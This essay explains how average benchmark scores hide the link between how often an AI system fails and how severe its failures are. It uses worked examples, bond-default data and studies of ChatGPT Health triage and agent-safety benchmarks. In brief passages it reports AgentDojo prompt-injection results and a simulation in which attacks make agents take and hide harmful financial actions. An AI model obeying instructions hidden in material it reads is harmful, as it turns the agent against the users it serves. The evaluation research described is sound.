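# Evaluating AI systems when the hardest cases are also the most harmful to get wrong

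## What an average score leaves out

Developers and outside testers judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, each with a rule for grading the system's answer. They usually report one number, the share of cases the system got right. That number is useful for ranking systems, but people also use it to judge whether a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is harder. The number doesn't show which cases the system got wrong or how much harm those mistakes would do. A system with a high average score can still be very risky to use if it fails mostly in the situations where failure does the most harm.

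Suppose two chatbots take the same test of 1,000 questions. Nine hundred are trivia, and the other hundred come from people in medical emergencies, such as a possible stroke, who describe a symptom and ask what to do. Both chatbots answer 95% of the questions correctly. The first chatbot's fifty mistakes are all on trivia, while the second's are all on emergencies, so it gets half of the emergency questions wrong. Few people would consider the two chatbots equally safe, but their average scores are the same.

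A *failure* is an output or action that does not meet a stated requirement. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does, or would do if nothing stopped it. A *condition* is a group of cases that share features affecting difficulty or stakes, such as trivia or medical emergencies. *Difficulty* is the probability that the system fails on a given case or in a given condition, so it depends on the system as well as the question. Emergencies, for example, are difficult for one of these chatbots and easy for the other. The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs in real use, which may be very different from the test's nine-to-one mix.

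Difficulty and severity are positively correlated when a system is more likely to fail on the cases where failure is worse. A chatbot that fails in emergencies is an extreme example. The correlation is negative for a chatbot that fails on trivia, because its more likely failures are milder.

### A failure is not yet a harm

*Harm* is damage to people or to things they care about, such as an injury, lost money, or a violated right. The fifty bad emergency answers in the example harmed nobody because they happened in a test. Even in real use, the person might ignore the advice, or a filter might replace it with the number for an ambulance. Such a filter is a *safeguard*, meaning anything outside the model's answer that can stop a failure from causing harm. Permission limits and human reviewers are also safeguards. The definition of severity includes the harm a failure *would* do so that testers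 can grade failures that harmed nobody.

Official definitions make a similar distinction. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve the term "AI incident" for an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. An event that could plausibly have led to harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The European Union's AI Act likewise defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident that leads to a listed outcome, such as a death (European Commission, *Article 3*). But in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" both for events that caused harm and for events that could have, so two counts of AI incidents may cover different kinds of events.

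Harm can also occur without a failure. A translation system that translates a fraudster's letter into perfect French has met its requirement, even if the letter costs someone their savings. Perset and Aranda allow for this by listing "use" next to "malfunction" and including misuse under "use".

A component that is harmless in one setting can be disastrous in another. The inertial reference software was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of the payload. So a tester who grades severity has to know what the system connects to, and a set of questions and answers usually doesn't include this.

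### What the average computes

A plain benchmark average gives every question the same weight. As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, the score is therefore the model's performance averaged over whatever mix of difficulties the test contains. If two models do equally well on easy questions but very differently on hard ones, a mostly easy test will give them nearly the same score.

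Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 popular benchmarks, in fields from mathematics to medicine, to see how evenly difficulty was spread. For most of these benchmarks, they ran twelve language models of widely differing ability, with up to 32 attempts per question. They fitted a statistical model from exam research, which rates a question as harder if it takes a more capable language model to answer it. This gives each question one difficulty for all models, whereas difficulty as defined above is one system's own chance of failing. In ten of the 25 benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread.

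The result shows that many headline scores contain a weighting that nobody may have chosen. That doesn't make those ten benchmarks bad. Sun and colleagues offer the even spread as a default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter, and they explicitly don't call it the right mix for every purpose. Their mathematics also implies that a score can miss how a model does on rare, hard cases. If an improvement or a weakness is confined to a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, the score can miss it entirely, however many times the tester repeats the run.

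An average score doesn't account for severity. Even if a benchmark's questions were spread evenly across difficulty levels, a trivia question would still count as much as a question about a stroke. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Anyone who treats an average score as a measure of risk is therefore assuming that the test cases resemble real use and that errors are about equally harmful.

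In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) find that accuracy, as medical machine learning uses it, treats a false alarm and a missed diagnosis as equally bad, although in most real decisions one is much worse. It also assumes that the patients in the test resemble the patients in the clinic, but developers often train medical models on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than doctors will meet. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) had already objected to using accuracy to choose between learning methods.

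Correcting only one of the two assumptions can make the score a worse measure of risk. Suppose that the two chatbots face one emergency in every thousand questions in real use, compared with one in ten on the test. Over a million questions, the chatbot that is weak on trivia will get about 55,500 trivia questions wrong and handle every emergency correctly. The chatbot that is weak in emergencies will mishandle 500 of them and get everything else right. If the test is reweighted to match real use, the chatbot that is weak in emergencies scores 99.95%, and the one that is weak on trivia scores about 94.5%. The order reverses only if the score also weights errors by the harm they do. On these numbers, the chatbot that is weak on trivia does less harm as long as one mishandled emergency is worse than 111 wrong trivia answers.

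The average failure rate is still a fair guide to *expected harm* if failures are equally likely in mild and severe cases. Expected harm is the probability of failure times its severity, averaged over real use. Otherwise, how misleading the average failure rate is depends on the covariance between failure probability and severity, a standard measure of how much they vary together.

The people who add the two assumptions are often not the people who built the test. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and catalogued 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. All 26 left significant risk on at least one of the five dimensions they scored, such as how comprehensive a benchmark is and how well users can understand it. The scores are expert judgements, and five reviewers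 who separately scored one of the benchmarks agreed only moderately. "Severity" here means damage to the benchmark's usefulness, so the scores are not evidence about harm to people. McGregor and colleagues also point out that many benchmark developers never meant their tests to support decisions about deployment, yet companies quote the results for commercial products.

A developer can state and defend such assumptions in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but the developer also has to explain how the test cases relate to that use and what harm the errors could do.

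### Severity in 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 tests built specifically for safety, which might be expected to do better on severity than tests of general ability. The team searched the proceedings of the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with preprints, for papers that paired the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), then filtered the results by hand. Two researchers independently coded ten benchmarks and compared their results, and the team tightened its rules. The researchers then divided up the whole set, and a second researcher checked each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, new batches showed no new patterns, but the team continued to 210 to be sure.

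Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 166 (79%) use pass/fail rates as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those, or one in fifteen of all the benchmarks, give the levels a principled basis, such as earlier research, an industry standard or an AI company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for their levels. Even graded scores may not be suitable for averaging, because it is often unclear whether the step from level 1 to level 2 represents as much extra harm as the step from 4 to 5.

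Yu and colleagues call these counts indicative. Coding until no new patterns appear is a sensible way to collect every kind of practice, but it does not produce a random sample, so the share among all safety benchmarks may differ from 79%. Still, the sample would have to be badly skewed for severity grading to be common practice. Pass/fail grading is sometimes fine, as when a benchmark covers one narrow hazard and every failure in it is about equally grave. It is a problem when one rate spans very different harms. Yu and colleagues criticize HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, for reporting a single attack success rate across such categories.

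The assumption that tests resemble real use is also weak. About 68% of the benchmarks consist of isolated, single-turn exchanges. When Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs, categories with similar scores differed about tenfold in exposure.

The gap matters more for *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as email, web browsers and payment services. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found two that weight failures by severity, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench. On the others, an agent that sends a needless notification can lose as many points as one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account.

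Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks, and two of the models are fairly close to the invented chatbots. On AgentHarm, where a user openly asks the agent to do something harmful, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe score of 0.06 and Grok 4.20 had 0.74. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads, the attacks succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% of the time against Grok 4.20. A plain average of the two scores is nearly a tie, with 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.57 for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues do not calculate that average, and they decline on principle to combine such different metrics into one leaderboard. The numbers are rough, since the AgentHarm figures rest on 50 tasks per model, but the reversal is far too large to be noise. Which model is riskier depends on whether a deployment will meet more malicious users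 or more documents with hidden instructions, and on what harm the agent could do to someone in each case.

### Across conditions and over time

Failure rates and stakes can "rise together" in two different senses, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The chance of failure and the harm it causes can rise together across conditions at a single moment. From its first day of use, a chatbot that is weak in emergencies is more likely to fail in an emergency than on a trivia question, and the failure does more harm. Nothing about the system or its users has to change.

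Failure rate and stakes can also rise together *over time*. Suppose an office assistant drafts payment emails in January for staff to check and send, and by December pays the invoices itself. Staff would probably catch a wrong account number in January, but by December the same mistake would lose money. If the assistant has also moved on to longer and less familiar jobs, and fails more often on them, then its failure rate and its stakes have both risen over the year. Yet its December mistakes might be equally common on large and small invoices, in which case failure rate and stakes are not correlated across conditions.

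Li and colleagues give several reasons why stakes grow with autonomy. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't catch an email that has already been sent. An agent can also compound an error over a chain of tool calls, and its actions change the files and accounts it will work from next. These are reasons to expect more severe failures, but they don't establish that failures become more likely. A developer may well lower the failure rate by improving the model, even as the stakes rise.

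Perset and Aranda observe that the potential for harm grows as AI systems spread, and that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. But if the number of users doubles and nothing else changes, the number of failures doubles while the probability and severity of each one stay the same. Wider use raises probability and severity together only if the new users bring harder cases with more at stake, or if people start to rely on the system for things they used to check.

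The two senses also call for different evidence. A tester can look for a correlation across conditions by breaking down the results of one test, if the test has enough cases in each condition and somebody has graded their severity. To detect a rise over time, the tester has to measure the same system repeatedly while it is in use. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent benchmarks and found none that systematically measures how safety degrades over extended interaction.

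## How correlation changes expected harm

A system's expected harm equals its average failure rate times the average severity of its cases, plus the covariance between failure probability and severity. Multiplying the two averages alone gives the correct figure only if failure probability and severity are uncorrelated.

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a given case, and *S* the severity of a failure on that case, averaged over the ways the failure could turn out. E[ ] means an average over the deployment distribution. E[*p*] is the average failure rate, or one minus the accuracy. E[*S*] is the average severity a failure would have across all cases, including those the system handles correctly. Expected harm is E[*pS*], the average of each case's failure probability multiplied by its severity. This assumes for now that there are no safeguards, so every failure does its full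 harm.

Written out, the covariance of *p* and *S* is

Cov(*p*, *S*) = E[(*p* − E[*p*]) × (*S* − E[*S*])]

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term leaves Cov(*p*, *S*) = E[*pS*] − E[*p*]E[*S*]. Rearranging gives

E[*pS*] = E[*p*]E[*S*] + Cov(*p*, *S*)

This is exact for any system and any mix of cases. The product of the averages underestimates expected harm when the covariance is positive and overestimates it when the covariance is negative.

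### A worked example

Suppose a system handles routine cases, demanding cases and crises, with the invented figures below. One unit of severity is the harm done by one routine failure. A severity of 1,000 has to mean a thousand times as much harm, and the ranked categories of a risk matrix (a grid of likelihood and severity levels) can't express that ratio.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Severity | Contribution to expected harm |
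|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 1 | 0.009 |
| Demanding | 9% | 5% | 10 | 0.045 |
| Crisis | 1% | 30% | 1,000 | 3.000 |
| All cases | 100% | 1.65% | 11.8 | 3.054 |

Each contribution to expected harm is the share of use times the failure rate times the severity. The average failure rate is 1.65%, so the system is 98.35% accurate. Multiplying that failure rate by the average severity of 11.8 gives 0.195 units of harm per case. The true expected harm is 3.054 units per case, about 16 times as much, and 98% of it comes from crises.

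The covariance between failure rate and severity is 2.859, which is the whole gap between 3.054 and 0.195. Crisis cases have a failure rate 28.35 percentage points above average and a severity 988.2 above average. Multiplying these and weighting by the 1% share gives 2.802. Routine cases add 0.063 because both their failure rate and their severity are below average. Demanding cases subtract 0.005 because their failure rate is above average but their severity is slightly below.

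Now take a second system that fails 2.5% of the time in every condition. Because its failure rate doesn't vary, the covariance is zero and its expected harm is the product of the averages, 2.5% of 11.8, or 0.295. This is about a tenth of the first system's expected harm, even though the second system's accuracy is lower, at 97.5%.

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that a crisis failure is 1,000 times as bad as a routine one. If it were only 100 times as bad, the first system's expected harm would be about 8 times the product of its averages. But as long as a demanding failure is ten times as bad as a routine one, the second system does less harm whatever severity the tester assigns to crises, because the first system also fails twice as often on demanding cases.

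Systems with the same 98.35% accuracy can differ widely in expected harm. One that fails only on routine cases has an expected harm of 0.0165, while one that fails in every crisis and otherwise only on demanding cases has an expected harm of about 10.07, 610 times as much. These figures assume a fixed mix of cases, but the mix may change over time.

### Why a weak correlation can matter

The error depends on how widely failure rates and severities vary, as well as on how closely they move together. Dividing the equation by the product of the averages makes this visible:

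expected harm ÷ product of averages = 1 + *r* × (σ*p* ÷ E[*p*]) × (σ*S* ÷ E[*S*])

Here *r* is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. For the first system, *r* is about 0.94, and the standard deviation is 1.9 times the average for failure rate and 8.4 times the average for severity. These values give a ratio of about 16.

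With the same two spreads and a correlation of only 0.1, expected harm would still be about 2.6 times the product of the averages. So a tester who finds a weak correlation can conclude that the product is roughly right only if failure rates or severities also vary little.

### The worst 1% of cases

Expected harm is an average, so it can be small even when a disaster is possible. *Expected shortfall* is the average harm within a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the 1% that did the most harm.

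Over 100,000 cases, the first system will on average fail in 300 crises, 450 demanding cases and 900 routine ones. The worst 1% is 1,000 cases, so it contains all the crisis and demanding failures and 250 of the routine ones. Their total harm is 304,750, so the expected shortfall is about 305. The second system will on average fail in 25 crises, 225 demanding cases and 2,250 routine ones. Its worst 1,000 cases have a total harm of 28,000, so its expected shortfall is 28.

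Crises make up 1% of use, but they are a different group from the worst 1% of cases because the first system handles 700 of its 1,000 crises correctly, and those do no harm.

Published definitions of expected shortfall can give different results when losses come in a few fixed sizes, as they do here. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, average over exactly the worst fraction of cases, which gives 305 and 28. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, averages all losses at or above the *value at risk*. At the 99% level, the value at risk is the smallest loss that at least 99% of cases stay at or below. That loss is 1 for both systems, so the average includes every failure and gives 185 and 11.8. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, and they rank the two systems the same way here, but anyone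 comparing published figures needs to know which definition each figure uses.

Value at risk alone would not distinguish the two systems, since it is 1 for both. It marks where the worst 1% begins but does not measure how severe the harm is beyond that point.

A tail figure is only as reliable as the estimated chances of the rare outcomes behind it, so Srivastava would report one only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Elsewhere, the method uses a *stressed loss*, in which evaluators assume that a severe but plausible event has happened and ask whether the system and the organization could withstand it, without having to estimate how likely the event is.

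### Average severity among the failures

With safeguards, a failure may do no harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected loss into three factors to allow for this. With each condition written out, their identity is

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × E[severity given failure and harm]

The first factor is the failure rate. The second is the share of failures that get past the safeguards and do harm. The third is the average severity of those harmful failures.

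This identity is exact even without a covariance term, because the third factor already includes the covariance. In the first system's 100,000 cases, the 1,650 failures would do 305,400 units of harm if nothing stopped them, an average of 185 per failure. Multiplying the 1.65% failure rate by 185 gives the correct figure of 3.054 per case. The figure of 0.195 was wrong because it used 11.8, the average severity of all cases. Most cases are routine, but crises make up a disproportionate share of the failures, so the average failure is far more severe than the average case.

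Suppose a filter catches half of the failures in every condition. Expected harm is then 1.65% × 50% × 185, or about 1.53. If the filter works less well in crises, the failures it misses will cause more than 185 in harm on average, and a developer who keeps using 185 will again underestimate the harm.

To prove their version, Srivastava and Sah assume that harm happens only when there has been a failure, and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. They acknowledge that the second assumption could be false, for example if an automated system handles more decisions and therefore encounters more unusual cases. In R-BED, Srivastava drops that assumption and makes all three factors depend on the configured system, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Harm from misuse, or from a system that worked as intended, is calculated separately.

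The identity is sound probability theory, but its factors can be hard to estimate. Srivastava points out that each one needs its own evidence. The failure rate requires tests on realistic cases, the second factor requires tests of whether safeguards work once something has gone wrong, and the third requires evidence about consequences. Srivastava presents R-BED as a specification that nobody has yet validated empirically.

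Srivastava and Sah's analysis of Knight Capital shows how easily the estimation can go wrong. In 2012, the trading firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah set this loss equal to P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer a failure probability of about 98% per release. The $500 million is their estimate of the firm's maximum exposure, and the 0.9 is their rating of how automated the trading system was, which they also use as the probability that a failure does harm. But expected harm is an average over all releases, including the uneventful ones, and $440 million was the loss from one disastrous release. The calculation therefore doesn't show that almost every release would have failed.

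### How lenders met the same problem

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan in much the same way. They multiply the probability that the borrower defaults by the *loss given default* (the share of the debt they won't get back) and the *exposure at default* (the amount owed at that point). Altman, Brady and colleagues (2002) found in *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates* that the credit models of the 1990s generally treated default and recovery as independent.

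But in the bond market, recovery rates tended to fall when default rates rose. *The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates* (Altman, Brady and colleagues, 2003), a later version of the same study, used prices for about 1,300 defaulted corporate bonds, mostly American, from 1982 to 2001. In 1993, when 1.1% of high-yield ("junk") debt defaulted, defaulted bonds sold for an average of 56.6 cents on the dollar. In 1990, when 10.1% defaulted, the average was 23.4 cents. Over the twenty years, the correlation between default rates and recovery rates was −0.72. Default rates alone explained 51% of the variation in recovery rates with a straight-line fit, and about 65% with a curve.

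We can use their yearly figures to calculate how much ignoring the link understates expected loss. The default rate averaged 3.50% a year, and the average loss on a defaulted bond, excluding missed interest, was 58.2%. Multiplying these averages gives 2.04%. Multiplying each year's default rate by that year's loss before averaging gives 2.27%, or about 12% more. Giving more weight to years with more defaults, the same correction as replacing 11.8 with 185, raises the average loss from 58.2% to 65%, and 3.50% times 65% is 2.27%.

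The error is only 12% here, compared with sixteenfold in the invented example, because severity varies much less. The correlation is strong in both, but the average loss on a defaulted bond ranged only from 38% to 77% over the period and can't exceed 100%, while severity in the example ranged from 1 to 1,000. The bond market is therefore good evidence that failure and severity can rise together in practice, but a poor guide to how large the error could be for an AI system.

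Altman and colleagues also simulated a portfolio of 250 loans under 100,000 economic scenarios. With loss given default fixed at 30%, the expected loss was 463. When loss given default varied at random around 30%, the expected loss was practically the same, at 458. When loss given default rose in the same bad economies that caused more defaults, the expected loss was 598, 29% higher than with the fixed rate. The 29% is probably an overestimate, because the simulation tied loss given default perfectly to the state of the economy.

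The evidence on bonds is mixed. In preliminary results that Altman and colleagues review, Carey and Gordy found that the correlation between default rates and losses was close to zero over their full sample and strong only from 1988 to 1998. Altman and colleagues also left out the huge 1987 bankruptcy of the oil company Texaco, which filed because of a lawsuit and whose bonds kept over 80% of their value. They say including it would have weakened their results, though they would still have been significant.

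The cause of the link affects how far it carries over to other fields. Altman and colleagues put more weight on supply and demand than on the state of the economy. In their account, relatively few investors specialize in defaulted bonds, so when many companies default at once, there are too many bonds for sale and prices fall, which makes each default more costly. A recession could plausibly cause more defaults and also reduce what a failed company's assets are worth, but economic growth explained recovery rates poorly.

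The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international standards for banks, requires that a bank's estimate of loss given default be no lower than the average over all observed defaults. For companies and governments, the bank must likewise estimate exposure at default using "a default-weighted average and not a time-weighted average". If exposure is likely to be larger when defaults are more common, the bank must add a bigger safety margin.

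Averaging over defaults corrects the expected loss, but a bank also has to survive a bad year. The Basel Committee's *Background note on LGD quantification* (2004) explains that if recoveries fall in downturns, the loss given default in a severe downturn will be higher than the average over all defaults. The rules therefore also require estimates that reflect downturn conditions where these matter. Similarly, an AI developer can get the right expected harm by averaging severity over failures, but that average doesn't show how bad things would be in a crisis.

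### Wrong-way risk

Exposure can also rise with the chance of failure. Suppose a company sells a bank a put option on the company's own shares, which lets the bank sell those shares to the company at a fixed price. The option becomes valuable to the bank when the share price collapses, which is also when the company is least likely to be able to pay. Bankers call this *wrong-way risk*. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) calls the risk "specific" when the nature of the deal links exposure to the other party's probability of default, as in this example, and "general" when that probability is correlated with broad market conditions.

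Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, apply the idea to AI agents. They replace the three credit factors with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its *blast radius*, meaning how many records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. A cyberattack on an agent could increase all three at once by inducing harmful actions, hiding them from the people who might reverse them, and giving the agent access to more accounts.

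Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions, of which 3% came under attack. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The results also depended on the choice of tail measure. As they added human review and ways to reverse transactions, the value at risk fell below their limit of $2,500, but the expected shortfall never did, because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 each still got through.

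Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters for illustration, so these figures are not evidence about real agents. They built the joint rise into the model by having an attack make harmful financial actions 45 times as likely at each step and multiply the blast radius by 2.5. The simulation does show that a condition covering 3% of sessions can double the expected loss if it makes several things worse together.

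### When the correlation is negative

A system may also be most reliable where failure would be worst, perhaps because its developer concentrated on those cases. A third hypothetical system, with the same mix of cases and the same severities as before, fails on 2% of routine cases, 1% of demanding cases and 0.1% of crises. Its accuracy is 98.11%, slightly below the first system's 98.35%. The product of its averages is 0.223, but its expected harm is only 0.037. The product overstates the harm by a factor of about six, and someone relying on it might reject a system that does about one-eightieth as much harm as the more accurate first system.

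Underestimating expected harm is more dangerous than overestimating it because the error can be much larger. Expected harm can't be negative, so the product of the averages can't overestimate it by more than the product itself, which is 0.223 for the third system. But it can underestimate expected harm by many times the product, as it did for the first system.

The sign can also depend on what the analyst compares. Altman and colleagues describe a model of bank loans by Jokivuolle and Peura in which riskier borrowers have higher expected recoveries. A safe company has to lose much of its value before it defaults, and its collateral will usually have lost value too, whereas a risky company can default after a small decline, with its collateral nearly intact. Across borrowers, default is therefore more likely where it costs the bank less. But in the same model, recoveries fall when the overall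 default rate rises, so the correlation over time has the opposite sign. An analyst who checked only one comparison could get the sign of the correction wrong for the other.

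## Where difficulty and severity rise together, and where they do not

Several mechanisms would make a system fail more often where failure is worse, and others would make it fail less often there. The evidence comes from a few domains, mainly medical triage, programming and professional ethics, and the sign of the covariance differs between them and sometimes within them.

### Why a system might fail more in severe conditions

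Severe conditions are often rare, which can leave a model with few examples to learn from. Training a model to be right on average also gives it little reward for getting rare cases right, so it may settle on answers that suit typical ones. Researchers have the same worry about AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. The effect depends on how often a condition appears in the training data, which can differ from how often it occurs. Most people who ask about a headache aren't having a stroke, but medical textbooks and websites describe strokes at length.

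Severe cases can also come with worse information. Someone who is confused or struggling to breathe may leave out the symptom that matters, and a relative may play it down. If time is short, nobody can run another test or ask a second question. Lack of time also increases severity, because a correction may come too late to prevent the damage.

Sometimes the same cause makes a case both more difficult and more severe. Fog makes a pedestrian harder for a car's cameras to detect, and late detection leaves less distance to brake, so the car is moving faster when it hits them. An illness with unusual symptoms is harder to recognize, and the patient gets sicker during the delay.

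In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into a possible case of this, covering about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. The agency cited four crashes in which a car entered an area of poor visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, with the system switched on. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. These crashes fit the fog example, but four crashes can't establish a correlation. Doing so would require the number of miles the system drove in poor and in clear visibility, and the number of crashes and injuries in each.

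Other mechanisms weaken or reverse the correlation between difficulty and severity. Developers may focus most of their testing on the cases they fear most. Severe cases can also be easier to recognize, as when someone's throat swells shut after a bee sting. And a system that tends to raise the alarm will make most of its mistakes on mild cases.

### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service meant partly to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*) tested how well it did this. *Triage* means sorting patients by urgency, and *under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

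The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added a misleading remark from a friend or relative, or mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and this produced 960 responses. Three physicians had independently chosen the correct level of urgency from four options. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

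These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

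The figures in the paper's abstract, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, are accuracies, so the failure rates are about 65% and 52%. They are easy to misread as failure rates because the abstract gives them while describing dangerous failures at the extremes.

ChatGPT Health failed most often on the mildest cases, next most often on emergencies, and least often in between. Whether failure and severity are positively correlated depends on the mix of cases the service receives. Suppose that 80% of real cases can be monitored at home, 10% need a doctor within weeks, 8% need one within two days, and 2% are emergencies. At the failure rates in the table, the service would fail on about 55% of all cases and 52% of emergencies, so the correlation would be slightly negative. If instead 10% can be monitored at home and 80% need a doctor within weeks, the overall failure rate falls to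 about 15%, less than a third of the rate on emergencies. One of the journal's reviewers argued in the *Peer Review File* that most consumer questions are non-urgent or of intermediate urgency, and that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on real use.

The pattern is much clearer if only under-triage counts as a failure. Emergencies made up 13% of the responses in the table but 33 of the 43 cases of under-triage.

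However, those 33 errors come from very few cases. The 64 emergency responses were to variants of just four vignettes, two about a worsening asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario produced 28 of the 33 errors. The sixteen variants of each vignette are not independent tests, particularly since, as another reviewer pointed out, most of the changes had little effect on the answers.

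The team later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six scenarios, 33 of 192 responses (17%) under-triaged the patient. Without the asthma scenario, 5 of 160 did (3%), which is lower than the rate for patients who could wait weeks. The evidence that this service is worse at emergencies therefore depends mostly on one asthma scenario.

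### What went wrong in the asthma case

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign of failing breathing, but played it down, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the service had trouble with cases involving an "element of time". The danger to the asthma patient came from how the illness was progressing, whereas a stroke is an emergency as soon as it is recognized.

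Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be underrepresented in the training data, but they didn't test this. Rarity alone probably isn't the explanation, because the service scored perfectly on textbook emergencies. A simpler possibility is that the service tends to choose the middle of the scale when it is uncertain, which would produce the same pattern even if extreme cases were no harder for it than moderate ones.

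In this test, missing information mainly made ChatGPT Health more cautious, which is not the effect the mechanism predicts. Supplementary tables to the triage paper show that without test results, accuracy on the mildest cases fell from 65.6% to 4.7%, because the service sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. In emergencies, accuracy was 53.1% without test results and 43.8% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Misleading remarks also did not increase under-triage in clear-cut urgent cases, although they did shift the advice when two levels were acceptable.

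The team also tested a safeguard, a banner that offers a crisis line to users who mention suicide, and it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted relative to severity, because the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not identified a method. In the supplementary tables, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses for patients with active suicidal thoughts who had identified a method and 23 of 96 for those who had not. Each total comes from a single scenario, so the evidence for an inversion is weak. There is good evidence that the banner appears inconsistently. In one scenario, adding normal laboratory results reduced its appearances from 16 of 16 responses to none, while in another, adding results increased them from 7 to 16.

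### Changing the format of the answer

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The service is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of people had access to it at the time. The objection has some merit because the test prompt asked for a single letter from A to D, even if the service would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users leave out symptoms, so clean, complete descriptions should make the task easier. They also acknowledge that a single letter can't express conditional advice.

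Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, then removed its answer format so that the models replied in prose. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it and asked for either prose or one letter. Two language models converted the prose answers into letters.

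| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Failures, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 19.4% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Prose | 21.3% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | One letter | 15.6% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, these models failed about as often on emergencies as on the whole set, so there was no sign that difficulty rose with severity. When the prompt used a patient's wording and the models answered in prose, they appeared to fail more than twice as often on emergencies. The comparison is rough because half of the 60 vignettes accept two answers, which makes them easier.

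Every emergency that counted as a failure in the patient's-wording prose condition was labeled "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". But the typical advice was to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or breathing got worse. The scale has no level for same-day care. A patient who followed the advice would be much safer than one who waited two days, so the 50% figure overstates the danger.

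The format can also create failures in the opposite direction. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers but in none of the 25 answers where it had to choose a letter.

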